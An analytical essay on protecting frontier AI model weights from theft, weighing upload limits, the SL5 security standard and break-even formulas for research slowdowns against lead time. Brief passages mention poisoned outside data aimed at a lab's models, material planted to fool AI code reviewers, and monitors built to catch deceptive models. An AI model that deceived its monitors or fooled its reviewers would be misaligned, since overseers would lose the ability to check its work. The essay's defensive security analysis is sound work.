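In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an American lab adopts such a limit after China steals one of its models. Its next model fills about 10 terabytes. The lab closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centers, so that copying the file would take more than three months:

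copying time = size of the file / permitted outflow

The lab has to limit outbound data to about 111 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 megabytes a second, for a 10-terabyte file to take 90 days to transfer out. That is about the upload speed of a modest home internet connection. Over an open link of 10 gigabits a second, the same transfer would take a little over two hours.

A slow copy gives the lab three months to notice the theft, and the stolen model is older by the time anyone can run it. In the earlier example, a lab with an eight-month lead faced an even chance of a theft that would cut the lead to two months, so its expected lead was five months. If slow copying leaves the lab five months ahead after a theft instead of two, its expected lead rises to six and a half months, the same as if the chance of theft were halved. The gain depends on a partial copy being of little use to the thief.

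*Text compression can help secure model weights*, a follow-up to the original upload-limit proposal by Rinberg and four co-authors, combines the limit with monitoring and response. Even if a hostile state seized a data center, the limit, combined with enclosures that destroy the chips when opened, would give the owner time to retake the building.

*AI 2027* calls the penalty to progress relatively low, but this is a judgement about a fictional lab, not a measurement. The scenario and its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), are also inconsistent about how much protection the limit gives. The scenario credits the closed connections with security at level 4 for three months, while the supplement describes restricting those connections as the main challenge in reaching level 3.

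### What the lab still has to send out

A lab can't set its upload limit below the traffic its business needs, so the burden of the limit depends on how that traffic compares with the size of the weights. Ryan Greenblatt estimated this for Redwood Research in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, which would total 800 trillion tokens.

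Greenblatt calculated the outflow on the optimistic assumption that each token compresses to a tenth of a bit. The table below extends the calculation to weaker compression and to a model the size of the one in *AI 2027*.

| Bits sent per token | Total outflow | Compared with 100 TB of weights | Compared with 10 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (roughly, with no compression) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large | 160 times as large |
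| 1 | 100 TB | The same size | 10 times as large |
| 0.1 | 10 TB | One tenth | The same size |

To compress its answers this much, a lab would keep copies of a weaker model, one whose theft it could accept, both inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, and the lab sends out only the information needed to correct the predictions. In a small experiment for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and reduced this information to less than one bit per token. Reaching a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

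The lab can also reduce the traffic by not sending customers their own questions back and by keeping most of a model's intermediate reasoning inside the data center. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers next to the data center, behind a second limit.

Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply preventing anyone from taking the weights without physically breaking in, and about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defence. These are guesses by someone who says they are not a security expert. Greenblatt also thought the labs' private data on how much text their models produce would settle much of the uncertainty.

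A limit on outflow protects smaller models less. At 111 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte file would take nine days to copy, compared with 90 days for a 10-terabyte file. The lab could restore the 90 days only by cutting its outflow to 11 gigabytes a day, but its customers would want as many answers as before. Compressing the weights has the same effect.

Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, Greenblatt pointed to a trend toward smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and to signs that weights might compress further than expected. Greenblatt guessed that in the scenario, China would probably have stolen the weights a second time despite the limit.

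The limit works best for internal models. A model that serves no customers can write large amounts of text without sending any of it outside, provided that the people and programs using it are inside too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* predicts that as labs approach full automation of AI research, they will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. If so, upload limits would best protect the models whose theft would lose the most lead time.

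Anthropic has used preliminary limits since May 2025. It introduced them with more than 100 other controls before it had established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed that level of protection. This let it test and refine them early. At that stage, the limits mainly helped the company spot and block unusual outflows, but it expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. The work also forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect other intrusions. Its announcement gives neither the rate of the limit nor any effect on research speed.

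A stricter limit could be much more burdensome. Under the SL5 standard, hardware would cap the data leaving each "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building that holds the weights. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel between buildings on encrypted storage devices. The drafters warn that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also say that a lab will need other controls if its weights are not much larger than the outputs it must let through. An upload limit is therefore a small burden for a lab that mostly sends out text, but possibly a very large one for a lab that spreads its training across the country.

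### Why a lab cannot wait to prepare

A lab can close network connections quickly, but other parts of strict security take years. The SL5 standard, whose first draft is dated March 2026, begins with buildings, hardware and organisation, which take the longest.

Staff would work with protected systems in shielded rooms built to the American government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Builders have to plan the shielding from the start. The chips would have to keep their memory closed to the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A lab that wants more secure chips has to persuade a manufacturer before the design is final.

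The lab would also need to sort every job into one of five levels of sensitivity, vet the people in those jobs and keep monitoring them. Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, so labs might need classified contracts or new legal powers. Early spending can't guarantee that a lab will meet every requirement. For example, the standard requires labs to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but its drafters say no current method works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

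The drafters belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 and wants labs to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the same group, gives a range of three to six months. Thiergart (2025), the project's co-leader, called in the talk *Security* for the main infrastructure work to happen in one to two years and judged the effort "probably about three years late".

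Others agree that the work can't wait. RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security would need investments "starting today" if AI improved rapidly. Gladstone AI warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that security "can't be bolted on later". In Dean's faster timetable, a lab raises its weight security from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. But Dean assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are better than people at cybersecurity. The security professionals Dean polled anonymously leaned toward thinking that SL5 would need government help of that priority and take more than six months.

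The option may still come too late. The standard is meant mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and its drafters cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Lifland quotes Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that AI may be able to build its own successor "in the near future". The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

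Even the six months needed to switch on strict security is long compared with an American lead of four to eight months. If a lab waited until it had built an automated researcher, it might finish securing the model at about the time its Chinese competitors built their own. To avoid this, the lab would have to start before the model existed, based on a forecast.

### Paying to prepare and paying to use it

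Preparing for SL5 costs mostly money. IFP's estimate for full-scale secure centers was tens of billions of dollars. Preparation also takes up some engineers' time, but most researchers can carry on as before. The security slowdown begins when they have to work inside the isolated network, and it continues for as long as they stay there:

lead lost = security slowdown × months under strict security

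At the same illustrative slowdown of 20 percent, a lab that worked under SL5 for two years would lose 4.8 months of its lead. If it prepared during the first 18 months and worked under SL5 for only the last six, it would lose 1.2 months, plus whatever research time the preparation took.

The models it built during those 18 months would have weaker protection. This matters little if Aschenbrenner is right that only a few future models are worth strict security, but it matters more if a stolen ordinary model would help a rival build the next one.

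Anthropic's six-week delay also shows why calendar time is a poor measure of lost research time. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, but continued its other research. Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's model, which estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

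The same model gives a larger effect for another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. If Anthropic maintained the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each wait is shorter than the pause, but it would apply to one model after another and keep the best tools from researchers. These model estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a single pause to install security could cause much less delay than restrictions that researchers work under every day.

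### Whether a lab would switch it on

A lab that has prepared strict security may still decline to use it, because the competition that discourages strict security today would be fiercer once AI was speeding up research. A former OpenAI researcher gave Gladstone AI a cynical account of these incentives, reported in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The researcher said OpenAI's leaders know that bad security will bring them at most "a slap on the wrist", while falling behind because of good security would make them lose their power. The researcher called this a guess, and Gladstone noted that not everyone shared this view.

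Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard shortly before applying it, which gives the objection some support. Greenblatt criticised the company for "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Outsiders don't know how many employees the change exempted, so Greenblatt also doubted Anthropic's claim that it was minor. The change was a small retreat from a standard much less demanding than SL5.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, but that doesn't commit either company to it. Anthropic's recent delay, which no incident forced, doesn't settle whether the company would follow the standard either. If the delay set progress back by only a few days, it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a 20 percent slowdown for a year.

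One response is to make SL5 less burdensome. Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce labs' productivity too much, and wants new methods that suit the industry. Thiergart also suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given security level. These rewards would help pay for preparation but would not restore lost research time.

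Another response is to take the decision away from the companies. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government would still need to decide in advance which capabilities should trigger SL5, and to set the threshold low enough to give labs six months to act.

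## Comparing the two losses in months

Whoever decides when a lab should switch on strict security needs to know roughly how large a slowdown the protection is worth. Two formulas, one for each loss, give a rough answer. Their inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

### One formula for each loss

The first formula gives the lead that a lab loses by working more slowly:

lead lost to security = s × T × (1 − f)

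The slowdown s is the share of research speed that the leading lab loses, T is the number of months the slowdown lasts, and f is the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's. If the leader slows by 20 percent and the rival does all its own work, the rival gains 20 percent of a month every month. If the rival gets a quarter of its progress from the leader, it also slows by 5 percent and gains only 15 percent of a month. The earlier examples of a 20 percent slowdown assumed f was zero.

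The second formula gives the lead that a lab keeps because strict security makes theft less likely:

lead saved by security = (p − q) × u × G

The chance of a theft over the same T months is p without strict security and q with it. G is the rival's lag behind the model it would steal, and u is the share of that lag it could close by using the weights. A thief with too few chips to run many copies would have a low u.

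There is little direct evidence on p. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, but victims may have failed to notice thefts or kept them quiet. G can be larger than the published figures, because those compare public models. If a lab's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a rival eight months behind the public model is 11 months behind the internal one.

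### The break-even slowdown

Strict security protects the lead as long as it saves more months than it costs. The two losses are equal when:

break-even slowdown = (p − q) × u × G / (T × (1 − f))

Suppose that a lab works under strict security for 12 months, that this cuts the chance of a theft by 40 percentage points, and that a theft would let a rival close three quarters of an eight-month lag. Strict security then saves an expected 0.4 × 0.75 × 8 = 2.4 months of lead. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on the lab's, a 20 percent slowdown over the year loses the same 2.4 months. If a quarter of the rival's progress depends on the lab's, the lab can slow by about 27 percent before it loses more lead than it saves.

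| Rival's lag (G) | Share of rival's progress that depends on the leader (f) | Lead saved | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 1.2 months | 10% |
| 8 months | 0 | 2.4 months | 20% |
| 8 months | 0.25 | 2.4 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 0 | 3.6 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 3.6 months | 40% |

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from state attackers, Brundage gives a 50 percent slowdown as an example of a burden that would be "simply untenable" for a company. The figure is hypothetical, and Brundage thinks most individual measures are much less burdensome, although adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. A 50 percent slowdown is also above every break-even in the table, so in these examples even a country that cared only about its lead over the thief would reject it.

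The result depends heavily on quantities that people mostly have to guess, so two people who agree on the formula and the lag can still disagree completely about whether to slow down. With an eight-month lag and a fully independent rival, the break-even is less than 2 percent if strict security would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points and a thief could close a quarter of the lag. It is 36 percent if security would cut the chance by 60 points and a thief could close 90 percent of the lag.

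The break-even also depends on how long strict security lasts. If the whole 40-point reduction came from six especially dangerous months, the lab could limit strict security to those months, and the break-even would double to 40 percent. This is a reason to prepare strict security in advance and use it only for a few crucial models.

A theft can take only the lead a lab still has. Suppose the theft would come at the end of the year and close three quarters of the remaining gap. If strict security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, allowing for this limit raises the break-even only from 20 to about 22 percent. If it cuts the chance from 90 to 50 percent, the break-even rises to 32 percent. A lab that still faces an even chance of theft gives up less by working slowly, because the thief would often have taken most of the extra lead anyway.

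### Counting leakage once

In the second formula, G should be the whole measured lag, which already reflects what rivals have gained from the leader's work through past distillation, hiring and copying, without stealing its weights. Subtracting those gains from the lag would count them twice. If China is eight months behind and distillation is worth four months, G is still eight months. Amodei's view, quoted by NDTV, that distillation can bring China "within a few months of the US frontier" also describes the gap after distillation.

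Leakage still affects the answer by changing the length of that lag. For an independent rival, the break-even falls to 10 percent if leakage has already cut the lag to four months, and rises to 30 percent if the leader curbs leakage and the lag grows to 12 months.

Curbing other leaks makes weight security more valuable, as in the earlier example, but it can also increase the lead lost to a slowdown, because a rival that learns less from the leader slows down less when the leader does. Suppose the curbs raise the lag from eight to 12 months and lower f from 0.5 to 0.25. The lead saved and the lead lost at any given slowdown both rise by half, so the break-even stays at 40 percent.

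Ideally, G would be the time a particular thief would otherwise need to get an equally useful model by any route. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, lists this among the quantities nobody has measured for sophisticated actors. The lag in benchmark scores is a reasonable substitute, but a rival may match a leader's scores without matching the abilities that the rival most wants to steal.

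Securing the weights probably changes f very little, because a rival can still query public models, hire the lab's staff and pick up its methods. A lab can't centralise methods on secured servers as it can weights, according to a RAND report on algorithmic insights. If strict security also kept those methods from rivals, it would save some lead time that the second formula leaves out.

### How quickly a thief's gain fades

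The formulas so far treat a month of lead as lost for good, but a stolen model goes out of date as the leader builds better ones. Suppose the leader rebuilds its lead with a half-life of six months, so that half of the thief's gain remains after six months and a quarter after a year. A year contains two half-lives, so the average over the year after the theft is:

average share remaining = (1 − 1/4) / (2 × ln 2) ≈ 0.54

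In the main example, the 2.4 months that strict security saves would shrink to an average of about 1.3 months over that year. Comparing that average with the first formula's undiscounted loss would lower the break-even from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

But that comparison allows for recovery from only one of the two losses. If the lead recovers after a theft because the rival has less to learn from a leader just ahead of it, the lead should partly recover from slow research for the same reason. Suppose we measure the lead at the end of month 12. Lead lost in earlier months has had longer to recover, and on average 54 percent of the loss remains. A 20 percent slowdown therefore also shortens the lead by about 1.3 months.

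The answer then depends on when the theft would happen:

| Time of the theft | Share of the gain left at month 12 | Lead saved at month 12 | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 25% | 0.6 months | 9% |
| Equally likely at any time | 54% | 1.3 months | 20% |
| Just before month 12 | 100% | 2.4 months | 37% |

In these figures, f is zero because this kind of fading already accounts for the rival's dependence on the leader, and a positive f would count that dependence twice.

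The discount does not apply to a theft just before a decisive moment, because the leader has no time to pull ahead again. Being certain to rebuild the lead within a year does not help if the outcome depends on which country has the stronger AI next month. Harjas's case of a stolen automated researcher is the clearest example.

A spy who can choose when to steal a model would also have a reason to wait for the most valuable one, although waiting increases the risk of discovery. Defenders therefore can't assume that a theft is equally likely at any time.

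The timing also supports an argument in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI development through American law. It says that racing ahead with present security could give China superhuman AI right after American companies build it. If the United States slowed down while it improved security as fast as possible, it might have a larger lead when it reached superhuman AI. By then, it would have regained part of the lead lost to an early slowdown, but none of the lead lost to a late theft.

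### A follower that learns from the leader

The six-month half-life is an assumption, but it is close to one that follows from a published model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November paper by an economist on agreements to pause AI development, describes a follower that advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × capability gap

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. In Gan's main scenario δ is 10.6 percent, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Gan doesn't include a theft of weights, but a theft would suddenly reduce the gap. If both countries otherwise kept a constant speed, the effect would fade at the same 10.6 percent a month, with a half-life of about six and a half months.

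Under the same equation, a leader that stops completely stays ahead for longer than the length of its lead, because the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes and ends up moving only at the speed of its own research. Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, diffusion has to account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

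That percentage is derived from two expert judgements, not from a measurement of how much China learns from the United States, and it is sensitive to those judgements. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

81 percent is the wrong value for f in the first formula, because the follower does not slow down by that much as soon as the leader does. It can still learn from the leader's existing advances. A 12-month halt that uses up a six-month lead corresponds to an f of 0.5, since 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 6. With f at 0.81, the formula would give a loss of only 2.3 months, although in Gan's scenario the follower would have caught up completely.

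In the constant-speed version, the lead lost is proportional to the slowdown, so if a year's halt erases the whole lead, a 20 percent slowdown for a year erases a fifth of it. With the same theft figures as before, strict security saves 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent, of the lead if the theft would come at the end of the year. The break-even slowdown is therefore 30 percent whether the lead is four months or eight. If the theft is equally likely at any time, the break-even slowdown is 10 percent for a four-month lead and 20 percent for an eight-month lead, the same as for an independent rival without fading.

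A rival of this kind also makes a long slowdown less dangerous. The earlier estimate that a 20 percent slowdown would use up an eight-month lead in 40 months assumed an independent rival. In Gan's constant-speed equation, if the lead is six months and 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a permanent 20 percent slowdown would shrink the lead toward, but not below, four and a half months of full-speed progress. The follower overtakes only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone. In the full model, that research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed when the two have the same capability.

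Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two competing firms whose capabilities each grow only through the firm's own work, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both firms have the same top speed, so a follower at full speed would close a six-month gap in six months if the leader stopped. In that model f is zero, and a slowdown shortens the lead by the full s × T. Chinese developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they clearly learn from American models but also do original research.

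Gan also estimates the value of slowing diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months to the 12 that the follower needs to catch up with a halted leader, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Gan doesn't model the cost of either measure, so we can't tell from this comparison which is the better policy. Slower diffusion would also make the effects of a theft last longer. In the constant-speed approximation, halving the rate doubles the half-life to about 13 months, which is another reason weight security is worth more when a lab has closed its other leaks.

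Even for an independent rival, s × T can overstate the loss. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a lab that halves the share of its computing power it gives to research, which in Gan's scenario slows research by about 29 percent for a given model and stock of chips. The lab then takes 22.1 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, so s × T gives a loss of six and a half months. At full speed the lab would have taken 18 months, so the actual delay is only 4.1 months. The delay is smaller because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing, so it reaches each later stage with more computing power than it would have had at full speed.

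Restrictions on how researchers use AI can have the opposite effect, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for research. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs. Lifland reports that applying this longer wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about three and a half to five months. The slowdown s therefore has to measure the effect on progress, not the time or computing power a security rule takes away.

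Both of Gan's papers describe a future period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering. Their numbers are therefore more useful to a lab deciding how to protect an automated researcher than to one protecting an ordinary model today.

### What an average leaves out

Comparing the losses in expected months also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three to cover the second. A three-month lead equals about 4 percent of the range at the start and half of it at the end. A month of lead saved near the end could therefore be worth several months saved earlier.

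Some losses may also be permanent. Thiergart suggests that a leading project sabotaged just as automated research took off might never catch up, and says nobody knows whether a setback of days, weeks or months would be enough to cause this. A victim of theft is better off because it still has its model and can keep working. But if the thief could improve the stolen model quickly, the assumption that the leader always rebuilds its lead might be wrong.

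Finally, comparing averages makes a certain loss of three months equivalent to a 50% chance of losing six. Gan's analysis of agreements does the same, since it assumes governments care only about expected outcomes. A real government might accept a smaller expected lead to avoid the risk of losing nearly all of it at once.

Suppose that a lab leads by eight months, and that strict security would cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent but slow the lab by 30 percent for a year. Suppose also that the rival is independent, there is no fading, and any theft comes at the end. Without strict security, the lab has a 50 percent chance of ending up eight months ahead and a 50 percent chance of ending up two months ahead, an average of five. With strict security, it has a 90 percent chance of being 4.4 months ahead and a 10 percent chance of being 1.1 months ahead, an average of about 4.1. If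 the lab goes by the average, it should choose looser security.

If the lab needs three months to test a dangerous model before a rival can build one, strict security gives it a 90 percent chance of having enough time, compared with 50 percent under looser security. If it needs six months, strict security gives it no chance, while looser security still gives it a 50 percent chance. A strong wish to avoid a sudden loss is therefore a reason for strict security only if the smaller remaining lead is long enough to be useful.

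## How far strict security slows research

The examples so far have mostly assumed that strict security slows a lab's research by 20 percent. The true figure depends on what researchers would have to do differently, which varies greatly by job. The same rule might take half a day from someone testing how the newest model behaves and barely affect a colleague preparing a long training run.

Most of the slowdown probably comes at the highest security levels. In its report on algorithmic insights, RAND says the measures at the lower levels closely match good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow. SL5 would be a much bigger change. According to Thiergart, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops.

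### Running a finished model

A lab can isolate a finished model far more easily than one it is still changing, because the software can stay the same for months and little besides questions and answers has to cross the boundary. RAND takes advantage of this in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which run trained models. The design divides a center into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware links that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would leave out every unnecessary feature and, for the parts that need the most assurance, use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified.

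A proof covers only one version of a component, so a team that rewrote its code daily would need a new proof each day. Even for finished models, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its restrictions make it less suitable for general use.

Companies that serve the public can use lighter methods. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described "confidential inference", a set of tools for processing encrypted data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. Anthropic treats this as one part of a wider effort to protect its weights.

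Restrictions on serving customers may reduce a lab's revenue, but they slow research only indirectly. They also protect the weights little on their own, because a thief needs only one copy and could steal one that researchers are using somewhere less secure. Lead time lost to security therefore comes mainly from securing research.

### Where research would take place

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would limit the strictest area, the weight enclaves, to work that uses the protected weights directly. Other research would take place on a larger isolated network around the enclaves, which could include offices in other cities connected by encrypted links.

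| Area | Work | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning and running the protected model; interpretability (studying what happens inside it) | Only tested and signed code, no interactive coding, a hard cap on outgoing data |
| Rest of the isolated network | Prototypes, experiments that AI models write and run, work on less sensitive models | No internet, shielded rooms, limited privileges for unreviewed code |
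| Outside the network | Work that needs no protected information | No connection to protected systems |

Researchers testing an idea on a small model could still write code and run it immediately, though they would usually have to work in a windowless room. They could no longer try things out step by step when fine-tuning the newest model.

### Fewer people and fewer AI agents

In a 2025 LessWrong post, an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave the personal opinion that many people in the field strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. The author considered access the most important problem. A lab can't let many people and AI agents run many kinds of experiments on its latest models without making theft much more likely. Staff who lose access have to use an older model or wait for a colleague to run their experiments.

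How much researchers lose by using only public models depends on how far ahead the newest model is. Brinton estimates this in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, using a chart by the evaluation group METR. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points above its public ones on a capability index. On Epoch's index, the frontier rose by about one and a half points a month. If a point is worth about the same on both indexes, researchers restricted to public models would be using tools about three months behind.

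Losing access to AI agents would slow research more as the agents took over more of the work. The Apollo Research employee thought withholding the latest models from researchers might not seem a large loss in 2025, but would be one once models performed as well as human AI researchers. The SL5 standard is designed to avoid this loss by bringing the agents inside the isolated network. There, the protected model could write experiments and run them before the code had passed full human review, as long as each experiment stayed in a confined environment. Researchers could use the model heavily without accessing its weights. Good software for confining experiments could therefore prevent much of the slowdown.

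The rules for people are harder to relax. Staff could use the network only from secured areas, where two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Only those with the highest of five clearances could enter without an escort, and the drafters describe that clearance as one for custodians of the weights. Taken literally, these rules would require a lab to clear most of its researchers to the top level or assign escorts to them. With one escort for every four researchers, a fifth of the people in the room would be escorts. New employees would also have to wait for vetting, though the drafters allow provisional access with extra safeguards.

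### Approvals and second checks

The Apollo Research employee expected researchers to wait for approval before running various experiments or using certain tools, and to wait again whenever a false alarm locked their workspace. For somebody with nothing else to do in the meantime, the loss is:

share of time lost = wait / (work + wait)

Waiting for approval slows debugging and exploratory work proportionally much more than long training runs. A half-day wait before a two-day experiment takes up 20 percent of the total time, while a half-hour wait before a ten-minute test takes up 75 percent. Researchers with several projects lose less, because they can switch to another one while they wait. A lab could reduce the delays by approving common types of experiment in advance and requiring individual approval only for unusual ones.

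When a LessWrong commenter asked how security could make research less efficient, Greenblatt's first example was having another randomly selected person inspect all of a researcher's code and commands in detail whenever the researcher wanted to do something non-basic with the weights. Random selection makes it harder for a spy to have an accomplice do the check, but the reviewer may know little about the code. Greenblatt didn't think more physical security would cause much difficulty.

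Human review takes up a larger share of the time as AI speeds up everything else. If a task takes ten hours and a colleague then spends an hour checking it, the check takes 9 percent of the total time. If AI agents cut the task to one hour and the check still takes an hour, the check takes half.

AI could also do the checking, which would remove most of the delay. But the SL5 standard's drafters warn that attackers may plant material designed to fool AI reviewers. A lab might let AI review most code and have people inspect only the commands that could copy or expose the weights.

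The ban on interactive coding inside an enclave would change researchers' work even more. They often type a command and look at the result before deciding what to type next. In an enclave, they would have to write the whole program and get it tested and signed before they could see what it did. Large training runs already work somewhat like this, since engineers prepare the code carefully and leave it running for weeks. But if a run failed because of a bug, thousands of chips could stand idle until the lab had tested and signed the fix.

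The chips would also reject unsigned code, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations. Engineers who tune those programs for speed would have to do most of their trial and error outside the enclave.

### An isolated network

Greenblatt's other example was a data center and office with no internet access. Staff couldn't look up documentation online, download a code library or use an outside AI tool, and nobody who needed the internal network could work from home. Its shielded rooms would also rule out wireless devices, cameras and video calls.

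A lab could reduce these losses by copying documentation and libraries onto the network. An AI assistant running on that network could answer many of the questions engineers would otherwise look up online. Work that needs the live internet, such as testing agents that browse websites, would be slowed more because a stored copy of the web doesn't respond as the real one does.

New data would also take longer to reach researchers. Under the SL5 standard, all outside data, including training data, test questions, code, images and sound, would first go to a separate staging area. Software there would screen it for attacks on the lab's models, and people would review the items it flagged. A lab could screen a large dataset once and use it for months, but a team that needed fresh data daily would face the delay each time. Stricter screening would produce more false alarms for people to review.

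A cap on outgoing data would hardly affect somebody who needs only a score or a chart, but it could delay interpretability research, which often records the numbers a model computes at each step. Suppose a model computes 10,000 two-byte numbers in each of 100 layers for every token. Recording them all would take 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens. Sending out that much data would take 18 days under the upload limit of 111 gigabytes a day in the earlier example. The lab might also refuse the transfer because large exports could contain too much information about the weights, as the Apollo Research employee pointed out.

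One proposal is to process data inside the enclave and send out only the results. The protected model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out. These methods save bandwidth, but they require researchers to decide in advance what they want to measure, which they often don't know early in a project.

The cap might rule out training one model across several sites, but the drafters speculate that sites using reinforcement learning could still do so by exchanging updates once a day on encrypted storage devices.

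### Vetted software and separated teams

RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists strong limits on software suppliers among its measures for SL5. For example, a lab might accept only software that it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. The Apollo Research employee guessed that a list of all the software that a frontier lab's researchers use would be longer than the post, and that independent developers maintain many of the items. The lab's own replacements could contain more undiscovered flaws, because far fewer people would have used them.

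Such limits would mostly slow early experiments, when a researcher might try several new libraries in an afternoon. Mature training code uses a more stable set of software, which a lab could check once and keep using. The author expected AI to help a lot with finding and fixing flaws in software packages, so vetting may take less work fairly soon.

Separating teams differs from other restrictions in that better tools can do little to reduce the slowdown, since its purpose is to keep information from people who might find it useful. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams, so two teams might repeat the same failed experiment. The Apollo Research employee also expected the shared sense of mission that helps a lab move fast to weaken as teams grew apart and security measures kept interrupting work.

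Some separation could make a lab more efficient. Another LessWrong commenter argued that isolating workers stops one person's mistake from spoiling everyone else's work, and that this benefit would grow as a lab added workers, including unreliable AI ones. This argument supports limiting who can change whose code, but not who can read whose results. A lab that wanted to protect only its weights could limit code changes and still let most results circulate.

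### Hardware that could reduce the checking

If chips never released the weights, whatever code ran on them, people would have less code to inspect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank areas of work on AI security. The participants ranked confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, fourth in importance, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification ninth.

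None of the three was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that the experts expected them to take a lot of money or effort to develop. Three of the authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which could benefit financially if labs followed some of the paper's recommendations.

A hardware module would probably help more with serving a model than with studying one, because customers only need answers, while an interpretability researcher needs to see and change what the module is supposed to hide.

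### Why safety research may suffer more

The Apollo Research employee thought that strict security might slow safety research more than capabilities research. Safety researchers have no general theory of how to make an AI safe, so most learn by experimenting on the most capable model available. For example, somebody designing a monitor to catch deceptive behavior has to test it against a model that deceives well, because a weaker one may make the monitor look better than it is. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can often start with small models and scale up what works. Interpretability work, which safety researchers use to check what a model is really doing, would also have to take place inside an enclave.

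Outside evaluators would face similar barriers. Amodei wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Under the draft SL5 rules, evaluators who used the isolated network would need the highest clearance or a constant escort.

If a lab values its lead mainly as time for safety work, strict security could hurt it in two ways, by shortening the lead and by slowing the safety work itself. Suppose the slowdown cuts an eight-month lead to six months, and the safety team works at 70 percent of its former speed. In those six months, the team could do only as much as it used to do in 4.2 months. The formula s × T × (1 − f) accounts for the two lost months but not the slower safety work.

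Rules meant to slow AI development can exempt safety research more easily than security measures can. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed barring labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it was trained. It suggested exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, as long as they didn't make the rule too complicated or easy to evade. A lab could not safely make the same exceptions in its security, because a spy could misuse a safety researcher's account as easily as anyone else's.

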